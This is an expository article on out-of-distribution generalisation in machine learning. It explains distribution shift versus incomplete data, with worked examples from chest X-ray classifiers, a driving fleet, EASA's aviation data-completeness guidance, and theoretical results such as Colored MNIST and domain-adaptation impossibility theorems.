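# Out-of-distribution generalisation in machine learning, and why more data does not settle it

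## The assumption that deployment resembles training

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning system's ability to keep working on cases that come from a different source than its training examples. A program that reads chest X-rays, for example, may learn from one hospital's archive and then be used at another, where the scanners, patients and radiologists' habits differ. Most standard machine-learning theory and most routine testing assume that no such difference exists.

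The usual setting is supervised learning. A developer collects pairs, each with an input x (an X-ray) and a label y (pneumonia or no pneumonia), and looks for a function f that gets from one to the other. A loss L(f(x), y) scores each prediction, say 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The training distribution P is the process, described as probabilities, that produces the developer's examples. The deployment distribution Q is the process that produces the cases the system meets in use. Each has its own expected error, or risk:

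R_P(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P

R_Q(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from Q

The new hospital cares about R_Q, but the developer has only a finite sample from P. Ordinary training therefore picks the function with the lowest average loss on that sample, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual justification for ERM, which is that the average loss on the sample converges to R_P as the sample grows.

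A flexible function can memorise its training examples, so the developer holds some examples back and measures the error on those. Suppose the held-out set has 2,000 images and the classifier gets 10% of them wrong. The standard error is about 0.7 of a percentage point, so 10% is a good estimate of R_P. This estimate predicts the error at the new hospital only under the i.i.d. assumption, that training and test cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Two million held-out images from the same archive would estimate R_P much more precisely but would not measure the gap between R_P and R_Q.

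*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021) illustrates the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data with a translation program trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents are in-distribution, but requests from ordinary users are out-of-distribution because their phrasing is more colloquial and their word frequencies differ. Such mismatches usually have ordinary causes. Tamang and colleagues mention biased collection, as when someone assembling a set of handwritten characters discards the illegible ones, and conditions that change after training, as when a model of electricity demand is used after the climate has changed and new renewable supply has been added. A dataset that only lacks cases its own collection process would eventually supply has a different problem, which is incompleteness.

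### What can change at the new hospital

Any difference between P and Q counts as distribution shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard division into covariate, label and concept shift, based on what changes and what stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. A new hospital may use a different make of scanner or treat more women, but any given image still warrants the same diagnosis. This shift would not affect a perfect classifier's accuracy, but a real classifier may be accurate only on the kinds of input that were common in its training data. Its error can therefore rise because the new scanner produces images unlike most of those it was trained on.

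In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. For example, pneumonia becomes more common but looks the same on an X-ray. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a predictor trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. By January it flags 5% of patients. To see how label shift affects a diagnosis, suppose that a certain shadow appears on 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and on 5% of those without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has about a 2% chance of pneumonia when the true rate is 0.1%, and about a 49% chance when the true rate is 5%. A classifier still calibrated to the August rate will label this patient healthy even when the real chance of pneumonia is close to 50%.

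Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so that the same image gets a different label. This is a real concern in radiology. Earlier work had pointed to differences in how common diseases are across X-ray collections. For example, *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis?* (2019) trained a model on each of four large collections and tested it on the other three. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more than 200,000 X-rays in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020), and came to suspect the labels. An enlarged heart was easy to recognise across collections, but other findings transferred badly. When they compared the original labels of the NIH collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, with later relabellings of the same images, the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, 100% at best) was as low as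 10% for pneumonia.

Some of the inconsistency in labels presumably comes from the software that extracts them from written reports, though Cohen and colleagues put more weight on disagreement among radiologists. Either way, when two hospitals label the same image differently, a classifier that sees only the image cannot match both. Cohen and colleagues advise reading such an output as "NIH pneumonia", a prediction of how the NIH archive would have labelled the image.

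These categories overlap. In the shadow example, label shift also changed P(y|x), so on a strict reading it could count as concept shift too. The distinction is useful because it identifies what stays fixed, which any correction has to rely on. Usage also varies. Tamang and colleagues extend "concept shift" to the arrival of new classes, such as when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown a fox.

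### Features that work only at home

An environment, or domain, is a single setting that data come from, such as a hospital, a city or a year. The support of a distribution is the set of cases that have a probability above zero. If the first hospital treats only adults, a child's chest lies outside the support of P, so further draws from P will never include one.

Models also fail on cases well inside the support, often because they rely on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not reliably in other environments. Arjovsky imagines photographs of cows, mostly on green pasture, and camels, mostly in deserts. A network that classifies them by the colour of the ground does well on these but fails on a cow on a beach. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, ground colour and animal shape fit the data equally well, and ERM does not favour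 either. Which one the network learns then depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner pick one rule over another when both fit the training data. If the training set also includes some cows on beaches, shape becomes the better predictor, and Arjovsky concedes that ERM would then learn to use it, given enough examples from even a single environment. More data therefore does stop models from relying on some spurious features.

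More data does not fix the failure in another of his examples. Let X1 be a random number with variance 1, let Y be X1 plus noise, and let X2 be β times Y plus noise, where both noises have variance 1 and β depends on the environment. The task is to predict Y. With β = 10, the best rule that uses both X1 and X2 has an average squared error of about 0.01, against 1 for the best rule that uses X1 alone. With unlimited data from this environment, ERM would still use X2, and by the standard of R_P it would be right to. But in an environment with β = −200, the same rule has an average squared error of roughly 865, while the rule based on X1 still has an error of 1. Adding data from a second environment, with β = 20, would show that the relation between X2 and Y varies, but ERM on the pooled data would still put heavy weight on X2.

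### Generalising, detecting and adapting

Yang and colleagues distinguish three tasks that people often confuse. Generalisation means giving right answers on data from the deployment distribution, Q, without having trained on any data from Q. Detection means noticing that an input is unfamiliar. Adaptation means adjusting the system once data from Q are available.

Detectors usually compute a score for each input and label the input "unknown" if the score falls below a threshold, as *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes. Detecting a shift doesn't make a system usable, since an X-ray system that correctly flagged every image from the new scanner would still leave the new hospital without any diagnoses. Other detectors compare whole batches of cases, and how well they work depends on the kind of shift. *Automatic dataset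 shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors that monitor a classifier's outputs against detectors that compare image features. Monitoring outputs worked better for changes in how common a disease is, but it caught fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of female patients in chest X-rays. With 250 mammography exams, it caught 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all the feature-based detectors caught at least 80%.

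Adaptation can start without new labels if one assumes which kind of shift has happened. Lipton and colleagues estimate the new label frequencies from the classifier's known error rates and its outputs on unlabelled cases. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of pneumonia cases and 5% of healthy ones, and in January it flags 9.25% of patients. If p is the true rate, then 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.0925, so p is 5%, and the hospital can correct the odds accordingly. But suppose instead that pneumonia has stayed at its usual 0.1% and a new scanner has raised the false alarm rate from 5% to about 9.2%. The classifier again flags about 9.25% of patients, and the same calculation wrongly puts the pneumonia rate at 5%. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for label shift in such a case, where the actual problem is covariate shift, can badly damage a classifier.

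A few labelled cases from the new setting can help a model adapt to it. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a scheme that first learns stable features from many environments, then learns local ones in the new setting. Local features can be useful, as in a forest, where a horizontal branch is decent evidence of a half-hidden bird. But Cohen and colleagues are wary of tuning a radiology model to one hospital, because it may learn only that hospital's labelling habits.

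Yang and colleagues count looking up documents at question time as adaptation for language models. In their example, a model trained before 2023 gives the footballer Lionel Messi's club as Paris Saint-Germain, although he has since moved to Inter Miami. Retrieving a news story corrects the answer, but the model has not generalised.

### What would count as solving it

Arjovsky's yardstick for generalisation is the worst case. If E is the set of environments that the system might meet, and R_e(f) is the risk in environment e, then the out-of-distribution risk is

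R_OOD(f) = the maximum of R_e(f) over all e in E

Arjovsky admits that taking the maximum over environments has drawbacks. One environment with very noisy labels can dominate the maximum and hide differences in all the others. Averaging over environments avoids this but requires their probabilities, which people rarely have in usable form. ERM also looks much better under the average. If new environments come from the same population as the training ones, and nobody knows anything more about them, Arjovsky judges ERM to be essentially the best method available.

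E cannot contain every possible environment, either. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) treats it as obvious that no model can generalise to test data with no resemblance to its training data, and Arjovsky calls the problem unsolvable without assumptions about the task. A fairer standard than generalising to everything is whether, within a fixed and realistic set of environments, a system that has seen no data from a new environment performs nearly as well there as one that has. Cohen and colleagues made this sort of comparison by leaving each X-ray collection out of training in turn. A model trained on all the collections outperformed almost every other model, but they attribute its advantage to training on images from the test collection rather than to better generalisation.

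### Out of which distribution?

All this assumes that someone can say what the training distribution P is. For an X-ray classifier, P is the distribution behind an archive that researchers can inspect. For a language model trained on much of the web, *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between inputs inside and outside the distribution as blurry. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, add that such a model has several training distributions: one for pretraining on raw text, one for examples of instructions and responses, and one for later training on human preferences. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary relative to the pretraining text but unfamiliar relative to the instruction examples. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow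 an instruction, and more knowledge of code would not help. The label "OOD" is therefore ambiguous unless the distribution is named, and outsiders often can see only part of the pretraining data or none of it.

One way to know what a model has seen in training is to build a small one from known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a language model from scratch on short stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain essentially no typing errors, and then introduces errors into a chosen share of the words. This gives good control over what the model has seen, but the model is very different from a commercial system. *OODBench* (2026), a test set for models that handle images and text, instead estimates with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open-source models have training data that overlap by no more than 5% with a reference set of its unusual images. Nobody can run that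 check on a model whose training data are secret.

*Contextures* (2025) argues the opposite: pretraining sets are now so large that a test case absent from them is very unlikely, so it is enough to study changes in the proportions of familiar groups. This argument has some force for kinds of input, but it does not cover the question about Messi, where the question was familiar and the right answer changed. The paper also argues that practitioners fine-tune on the new distribution anyway, which is adaptation again. Wide coverage also makes good scores harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes.

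### The two claims

Many researchers hold that out-of-distribution generalisation is a central and unsolved problem. More precisely, the claim is that shifts large enough to matter are routine in real use, that they cause a substantial share of serious failures, and that no known method can, without data from Q, bring R_Q close to what training on such data would achieve across a realistic set of environments. A method that did this for hospitals, cities and years absent from its training data would refute the claim, as would good evidence that realistic shifts rarely degrade performance much.

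The other claim is that data alone cannot solve the problem. If the learning method is held fixed, adding examples before deployment still leaves R_Q well above that same level in some realistic deployments. The weak form of the claim covers only more draws from P. The strong form also covers data from additional environments, including everything a developer could collect except data from Q itself. The strong form would be false if error in unseen environments fell reliably to that level as the training data grew in size and variety.

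## Distribution shift and incomplete data compared

More data fixes some failures but not others. To tell them apart, a developer can ask whether a failure would eventually disappear if they kept collecting examples forever from the same places, with the same instruments and habits. If it would, the dataset was incomplete; otherwise the cause is something else, most often distribution shift. This test assumes the model is flexible enough to fit the right rule, since a model that can fit only straight lines will get a curve wrong however many points it has.

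### Three gaps in a driving fleet's data

Suppose a company trains a driving system on recordings from its own cars, which all work in one warm city. Once in every 100,000 trips, on average, a car comes upon a mattress lying in the road. If trips are independent and p is the chance of a mattress on any one of them, the chance that n trips include no mattress at all is

(1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small.

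With p = 1/100,000, that chance is about 37% after 100,000 trips and about 0.005% after a million. The missing mattress is therefore a case of incomplete data, which more trips can fix. It may take more than a million trips, though, because a million will include only about ten mattresses, which may not be enough for the system to learn what to do.

The same cars never drive in snow, so p = 0 and snow lies outside the support of P. The chance that the data will lack snow is 100%, whether the company records a hundred trips or a hundred billion. Similarly, the handwriting archive that Tamang and colleagues describe would lack illegible characters at any size. A car trained without snow might still handle it if what it has learned about wet roads carries over. Whether it does depends on the car's inductive bias, and the company cannot check this with recordings from the warm city.

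Now suppose the city bans right turns at red lights. The company's archive holds 1,000 recordings of drivers who turned right on red, correctly at the time, and after the ban it gains 50 recordings a month of drivers who wait. The camera images look the same before and after, so this is concept shift. A month after the ban, about 95% of the examples still show drivers turning. If the company adds another 9,000 old recordings, the share rises to 99.5%, and the extra data strengthen the wrong answer. The new recordings do come from Q, but even with only the original archive they would take 20 months to equal the old ones in number, so deleting old data would work much faster.

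### The long tail

Developers worry less about a single rare case, such as the mattress, than about the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose there are 10,000 such kinds, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on a given trip, together making up 1% of trips. After a million trips, the fleet will have encountered about 6,300 of them. The other 3,700 or so still account for 0.37% of trips, or about one in 270. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day would encounter an unseen kind of case about 37 times a day.

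Statisticians call this quantity the missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) defines it as the total probability of everything that has not appeared in the sample. If kind j has probability p_j, its expected value after n trips is

E[M_n] = the sum over all kinds j of p_j (1 − p_j)^n

In the example, ten million trips would cut the missing mass to about one trip in two million. It falls that fast because the example assumes all the kinds are equally rare. Suppose instead the tail has three layers, each making up 1% of trips, with kinds that occur once in a million, once in ten million and once in a hundred million trips. The missing mass is then about 2.3% after a million trips, 1.3% after ten million and 0.37% after a hundred million. Each tenfold increase in data removes only about one percentage point. The problem is still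 incomplete data, since the missing mass does go to zero as trips accumulate, but the company may not be able to afford enough trips to get it close to zero.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities p_j, or even how many kinds there are. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and Good published the result in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is

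G = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

In the example with 10,000 kinds, about 3,700 will have turned up exactly once by the millionth trip, so G is 0.37%, which matches the true value. The estimate works because a trip whose kind occurred exactly once would have been new to a fleet that had made all the other trips, and G is the share of such trips.

The estimate's absolute error is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case expected squared error lies between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, which for a million trips means a typical error of about 0.08 of a percentage point. The missing mass is also unlikely to be far above its expected value. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a bound of e^(−ε²n) on the chance that it exceeds that value by ε or more, which is about 0.01% for a million trips and an excess of 0.3 of a percentage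 point.

Safety engineers need relative accuracy when the tolerable rate is very low, and G does not guarantee it. An error of 0.08 of a percentage point is eight trips in 10,000, which is far too large for ruling out an event that happens once in ten million trips. G is zero if every kind seen so far has appeared at least twice, even though unseen kinds may well remain. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the missing mass is consistent in this relative sense.

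G also depends on how we sort trips into kinds. If every trip counts as its own kind because no two match pixel for pixel, every kind occurs once and G is 100%. If the only kinds are "day" and "night", G will be zero by the end of the first week.

G estimates only how much of P is still unseen. Snow has zero probability under P, so it adds nothing to G, and a fleet in the warm city could bring G close to zero without a single snowy trip. A low Good-Turing estimate is good evidence that the next trip in the same city will be of a familiar kind, but it is no evidence about trips in any other city.

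### The variable nobody recorded

Some datasets have many rows but lack a column that affects the outcome. Suppose the fleet logs each car's speed and stopping distance but not whether the road was wet. At a certain speed, the cars stop in 30 metres on dry roads and 50 metres on wet ones, and 80% of the trips are dry. A model given only the speed minimises its average squared error by predicting 34 metres, which is 4 metres too long for dry roads and 16 metres too short for wet ones. Logging a million more trips would make the 34-metre estimate more precise but would not reduce those errors.

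This fault fails the test because unlimited further draws don't remove it, but it doesn't require distribution shift. It occurs even in the home city, where P and Q are the same, and gets worse when the cars move to a wetter city. If 60% of trips there are wet, the average stopping distance at that speed is 42 metres, so the relation between the recorded input and the label has changed, although the physics of braking has not. An engineer who has only the log would call this concept shift. If the log included wetness, it would be covariate shift, a change in how often the roads are wet, and a model trained on both speed and wetness could handle it without any data from the new city. Part of what looks like a changed relation between x and y may therefore come from a missing measurement that a sensor could supply.

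### What counts as one draw

So far, each trip has counted as one draw. In medicine, counting each scan that way can be badly misleading. A developer with 100,000 scans from three hospitals has a large sample of scans but a sample of only three hospitals. If one hospital in five uses a certain make of scanner, there is a 51% chance that three hospitals picked at random will all lack it, and more scans from those three will not change that. With thirty hospitals, the chance falls to 0.1%.

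The same holds for measuring how well a classifier will do elsewhere. Suppose its error rate averages 10% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of s = 5 percentage points from one hospital to another. With N scans divided equally among m hospitals, the standard error of the estimated average is roughly

√(s²/m + 0.1 × 0.9/N)

With 100,000 scans from three hospitals, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points. A million scans from the same hospitals would leave it at 2.9, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term. Only 1,000 scans spread over thirty hospitals would reduce it to 1.3. This advantage depends on how much hospitals differ. If s were half a percentage point, the standard error would be 0.3 for the 100,000 scans from three hospitals and about 0.95 for the 1,000 scans from thirty. Adding environments helps more than adding examples when the environments vary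 a lot and the developer already has many examples from each.

Gilles Blanchard and colleagues proposed a learning theory of this kind in 2011. In the version set out in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017), each environment is a probability distribution over input-label pairs and is itself drawn from a further distribution, μ, so a new hospital is one more draw from μ. A learner therefore has two sample sizes, the number of environments and the number of examples from each.

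The paper also proposes giving the classifier a batch of unlabelled scans from the same hospital along with the scan to be classified, on the hypothesis that the inputs alone carry information about the environment. If the whole batch is unusually dark, for instance, the classifier can treat darkness as a property of the scanner rather than the patient. The method cannot help when hospitals differ only in their labelling habits. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places the approach between adaptation and generalisation because it uses unlabelled cases from the new setting, and adds that earlier work had not established when the approach helps.

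A shortage of environments also hampers meta-learning, in which a model trains on many separate tasks so that it can learn new ones more easily. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) lists obtaining sufficiently diverse training tasks among the main challenges. The method can work with few examples per task, but it needs many different tasks.

All of this treats hospitals as random draws, but real data comes from hospitals that agreed to share it, and those may be mostly large teaching hospitals in rich countries. If small rural clinics never take part, they will be missing from the developer's data just as snow is missing from the fleet's, and adding a thousand more teaching hospitals would not supply them.

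### Is all shift incompleteness on a larger scale?

If the unit of sampling changes, the difference between shift and incompleteness may depend only on where the collecting stopped. Snow is missing from the data because the company works in one city. A company that picked cities at random worldwide would soon have plenty of it. The same goes for scanners, accents and camera angles. On this reading, every shift is incompleteness at a larger scale, and the cure is to widen the collection until it covers all the environments that matter.

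This is mathematically possible because averaging all the environments, weighted by μ, gives a single distribution. Picking a new environment for each example gives i.i.d. samples from that distribution. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) treats the environment as a random variable in this way, and notes that a learner may ignore environments and pool the examples as though they came from one source.

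Pooling data can fail when the same input has different correct answers in different environments. Suppose half the trips come from countries that allow right turns on red and half from countries that forbid them, and that the junctions look alike. A model that sees only the camera image will be wrong half the time, even with unlimited data from every country, because it also needs the country to choose correctly. *Posterior Drift* allows for this with metadata, information about the environment that the learner has at test time. Without metadata, collecting data from more environments makes the data complete but leaves the answer ambiguous, as with the unrecorded wet roads.

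A harder objection is that even a company that picks cities at random cannot sample future years, because those recordings do not exist yet. If a city council is to vote in the spring on right turns, no archive assembled this winter contains the outcome, however many cities and decades it covers. On this second reading, a changing world causes some shift that no data collected beforehand could have removed.

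A defender of the larger-scale reading can reply that years are also draws, and that a long enough history contains many changes of rule. A system trained on such a history might learn that rules change and that it should look out for new signs. That would be useful, but it would not enable the system to predict which rule comes next. What the system learned would also apply only if future changes resembled past ones, which is the i.i.d. assumption again, applied to changes instead of trips.

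The larger-scale reading holds for snow, and for hospitals insofar as someone can reach them and record what distinguishes them, but not for the council's vote, which changes the rule. Whether the strong claim that data alone can solve the problem is true therefore depends a good deal on how much of the shift in real deployments is like snow and how much is like a rule change.

### How aviation guidance defines complete data

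Safety regulators need a working definition of "enough data". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its definition on a system's intended use rather than on how the data was collected. The definition appears in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It relies on the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of operating conditions in which a machine-learning component should work. The ODD describes these conditions with parameters such as altitude or time of day, each with a range and a distribution.

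EASA defines a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the entire ODD, as judged against the developer's own data requirements. A dataset is representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs in actual use. Both definitions depend on the conditions in which the system will be used, so a gap that makes a dataset "incomplete" in EASA's sense may count as shift under the fleet test. For example, a dataset of a hundred billion trips in the warm city is incomplete if the ODD includes snow. Removing snow from the ODD may make the same dataset complete, but the company then can't operate the car in snow.

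To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the space of operating parameters into boxes and counting the data points in each. Because the boxes come from the ODD rather than the data, this method reveals gaps that the Good-Turing estimate misses, such as an empty box for snow. The drawback is the number of boxes. Six parameters with ten intervals each produce a million boxes, and a seventh raises the total to ten million. For images, EASA concedes that such parameters may be too shallow a description, as nobody can codify every possible background. It also reports, from the EU-funded research project MLEAP, that assessing completeness takes several methods and, in most cases, a great deal of expert judgement. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* offers a grid for choosing among the methods.

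Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A million trips that match real frequencies contain about ten mattresses, which may be too few to cover that part of the ODD. Adding 5,000 staged mattresses would improve coverage but make mattresses about 500 times as common in the data as on the road. EASA wants both properties in each of the training, validation and test sets, and it permits synthetic data to fill gaps, so developers must decide how much of one to give up for the other.

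EASA also has a term, "novelty", that comes close to the unrecorded variable. A novelty is a case that falls inside the ODD as written but would have fallen outside if the ODD had included at least one more parameter. For example, an ODD that lists speed and daylight but not road surface will accept an icy road as an ordinary case. Counting boxes in the grid will not reveal the mistake, because the grid has no axis for road surface. Completeness is only as good as the list of parameters, and developers have had little help in choosing them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, criticises EASA for giving no further guidance on how to define an ODD, and proposes a tabular language for doing so.

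These definitions are not yet settled rules. Issue 02 appeared in March 2024, and its foreword describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). It took comments on a proposed Issue 03 until August 12, 2026 (EASA, 2026).

Issue 02 describes data from a different time than the training data as likely to be out of distribution. It also excludes systems that keep learning in operation. If aviation introduced a new rule like the ban on right turns, a system approved on those terms could not learn it from its own experience, so its developer would have to collect new data and train a new version.

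## What theory proves about data from the wrong distribution

No quantity of recordings from a warm city can determine how a driving system should act in snow. To prove this, suppose two rules, f and g, agree on every input in the support of P but disagree on some inputs outside it. The developer's sample consists of inputs drawn from P and labelled by the correct rule. Its distribution is the same whether that rule is f or g, because both give the same label to every input that can appear. A learning method that has only the sample therefore produces the same result in both cases, although the right answers outside the support differ. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

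Suppose the labels are yes-or-no, and f and g disagree on every case outside the support. Each answer the learner gives there is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so its two error rates on those cases add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. This is true for any number of training examples. The learner's answers outside the support depend on its inductive bias, which researchers can work out for some kinds of network.

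### A variable that never changes in training

Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied inputs that are strings of bits, each +1 or −1. Suppose the correct answer is x1·x2, the product of the first two bits, but x1 equals 1 in every training example. Then x1·x2 equals x2 throughout training, so a network that answers x2 makes no errors on the training data, but it is wrong whenever x1 is −1. Many other functions also fit the training data. If f(x) fits, so does f(x) + (1 − x1)·Δ(x) for any function Δ, because 1 − x1 is zero throughout training.

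Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits, and the degree of a product is the number of bits in it. Abbe and colleagues found that several types of network learn the rule that fits the data with as little weight as possible on high-degree products. Here, that rule is x2, which has degree 1, rather than x1·x2, which has degree 2. They proved this for random-features models, networks in which only the last layer is trained and the earlier weights stay random. The proof assumes a suitable activation function, a target that depends on only a few bits, and a very large network and input. They also proved a version for some linear networks, but only for linear targets.

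For Transformers, the family of architectures behind current language models, the evidence is experimental. In one experiment, the inputs were strings of 15 bits, each 1 or −1, and the target was the product of two of those bits. The training set left out the strings in which both of these bits were −1. It contained all 24,576 other strings, so there was no more data of that kind to collect. The Transformer learned a rule close to x1 + x2 − 1, which gives the right product for the three combinations of the two bits in the training set, but gives −3 instead of 1 when both bits are −1.

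Another of their examples is a majority vote among three people, in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote no during training. The lowest-degree rule that fits is

(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − x1·x3 − x2·x3)/2

The formula gives the right result for all six combinations that occur. But if voters 1 and 2 both vote no and voter 3 votes yes, it gives +1, which counts a motion that lost by two to one as passed.

Even a small gap between training and use can cause large errors. Suppose the target is the product of all 15 bits and the training set includes every string with at most ten −1s, which is about 94% of all possible strings. A theorem of Abbe and colleagues implies that the lowest-degree rule fitting this data has a mean squared error above one million over all strings, although the right answer is always 1 or −1. Real networks follow the lowest-degree rule less exactly. In an experiment with an ordinary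 multilayer network, the weight on the full product shrank as the researchers lowered the number of −1s allowed.

A bias towards low degree isn't a defect in itself, since a network with this bias would have been right on every unseen string if the target had been x2. The bias is weaker with ReLU, a very common activation function, and very large learning rates can leave more weight on high-degree products. Designers can sometimes choose a better bias. If they know that x1 and x2 are interchangeable, they can build this into the network. The training answer for (1, −1) then also determines the answer for the unseen (−1, 1), and only (−1, −1) remains undetermined. But that knowledge has to come from the designers, because no sample with x1 fixed at 1 could supply it.

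### A misleading feature inside the support

A model trained on unlimited data can also be wrong about cases that P covers thoroughly. A standard demonstration is Colored MNIST, introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) and built from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The researchers put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a digit's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other (85% overall), but only 10% in the test environment. Every combination of shape and colour occurs in all three environments.

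The weight that each feature deserves is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. In the pooled training data these are

shape: ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10

colour: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

Shape and colour err independently, and the classes are about equally common. The best predictor under P therefore adds the evidence from shape and colour when they point to the same class, and subtracts one from the other when they conflict. In a conflict, the evidence from colour is always stronger, and the class it indicates is correct about 65% of the time. So the best predictor follows colour on every image. Even with infinitely many training images, it would score 85% in training and 10% at test.

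The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. The training score is above the theoretical best of 85%, presumably because the network memorised some of its images. Minimising the error in the worse of the two training environments, instead of the average error, would not have helped, because even in the environment where colour is less reliable, it predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, compared with 75% for shape.

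This result depends on the 25% label noise. With 5% noise, the log-odds for shape would be 2.94, and the best predictor would follow shape and score 95% in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues raise this objection to their own work in an imagined dialogue between two graduate students. If some rule makes no errors in any environment, aiming for zero training error is a sensible way to find it, though this may take data from many environments. They expect labels that people assign by looking at a picture to come fairly close to allowing such a rule. A biopsy result that a model has to predict from an X-ray may not. More data is therefore more likely to help with recognising cows than with predicting biopsy results.

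Colored MNIST also shows a problem with comparing a system with one trained on data from Q. A model trained on the test environment would learn the reversed relationship between colour and label and would score 90%. A model that ignores colour can reach only 75%, so even perfect reliance on stable features would leave a gap of 15 percentage points. Without data from Q, nobody could know that the relationship had reversed.

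### What more data can reduce

A general bound relates error before and after a shift. In the notation used here, the version by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, is

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½·d(P, Q) + λ

where h is any rule in the class H that the learner can choose from. To get the distance d, take two rules in H and compare how often they disagree under P with how often they disagree under Q. Twice the largest such gap, over all pairs of rules, is d. It ignores differences between P and Q that no pair of rules in H would pick up, such as a change in file names. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that any single rule in H can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in H works well in both places.

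More labelled data from P helps the developer find a rule with a low R_P(h), but only down to the lowest value possible in H. Developers can estimate d by training a classifier to tell unlabelled inputs from the two sources apart, and more unlabelled data makes the estimate more precise. It doesn't change the true distance or λ, and nobody can estimate λ without labels from Q. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound with a separate term for the error from finite data, proportional to 1/√n for n training examples. Going from 10,000 examples to a million cuts that term to a tenth and leaves the terms for the shift unchanged.

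Labels from Q can reduce the effect of the shift. Suppose the learner minimises a weighted average of its errors on the two sources, with weight α on Q. Ben-David and colleagues show that the shift then contributes at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), which goes to zero as α approaches 1. But a few labelled cases from Q give a noisy estimate of the error, so the best α depends on how many there are and how far apart the distributions are.

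A high value of the bound doesn't prove that a rule will fail. In Colored MNIST, for example, if we treat each image as just a shape and a colour, the two features point to different classes in 32.5% of training images and 70% of test images, so ½d is 0.375. The best joint rule is to follow shape, which has 25% error on both training and test images, so λ is 0.5. The bound is then 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.025 for the colour rule and 1.125 for the shape rule. Neither figure is informative, because no error rate can exceed 1, and the colour rule even gets the lower one. Proving that failure is unavoidable requires a different kind of theorem.

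### Two impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked what has to be true of P and Q for any learning method to succeed. The learner is given unlabelled inputs from Q as well as labelled examples from P. They considered three conditions, namely a small distance d, a small λ, and covariate shift, where each input keeps the same label probabilities. Earlier work had shown that a small d and a small λ are together enough, even for plain ERM. The 2010 paper proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

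One theorem assumes covariate shift and a small λ, and the other assumes covariate shift and a small d. In both cases, P and the inputs of Q can be chosen so that, for every learner, some labelling that meets the assumptions leads to an error of at least 50% on Q with probability at least one half. This holds however many samples the learner has from P and from the unlabelled inputs of Q.

The theorems also place mild conditions on the class H. For the theorem with small λ, H must contain rules that are nested like thresholds, where a higher cut-off accepts everything a lower one accepts and more. For the theorem with small d, the VC dimension of H (a standard measure of its flexibility) must be much smaller than the number of possible inputs, which is always true when the VC dimension is finite and the set of inputs is infinite.

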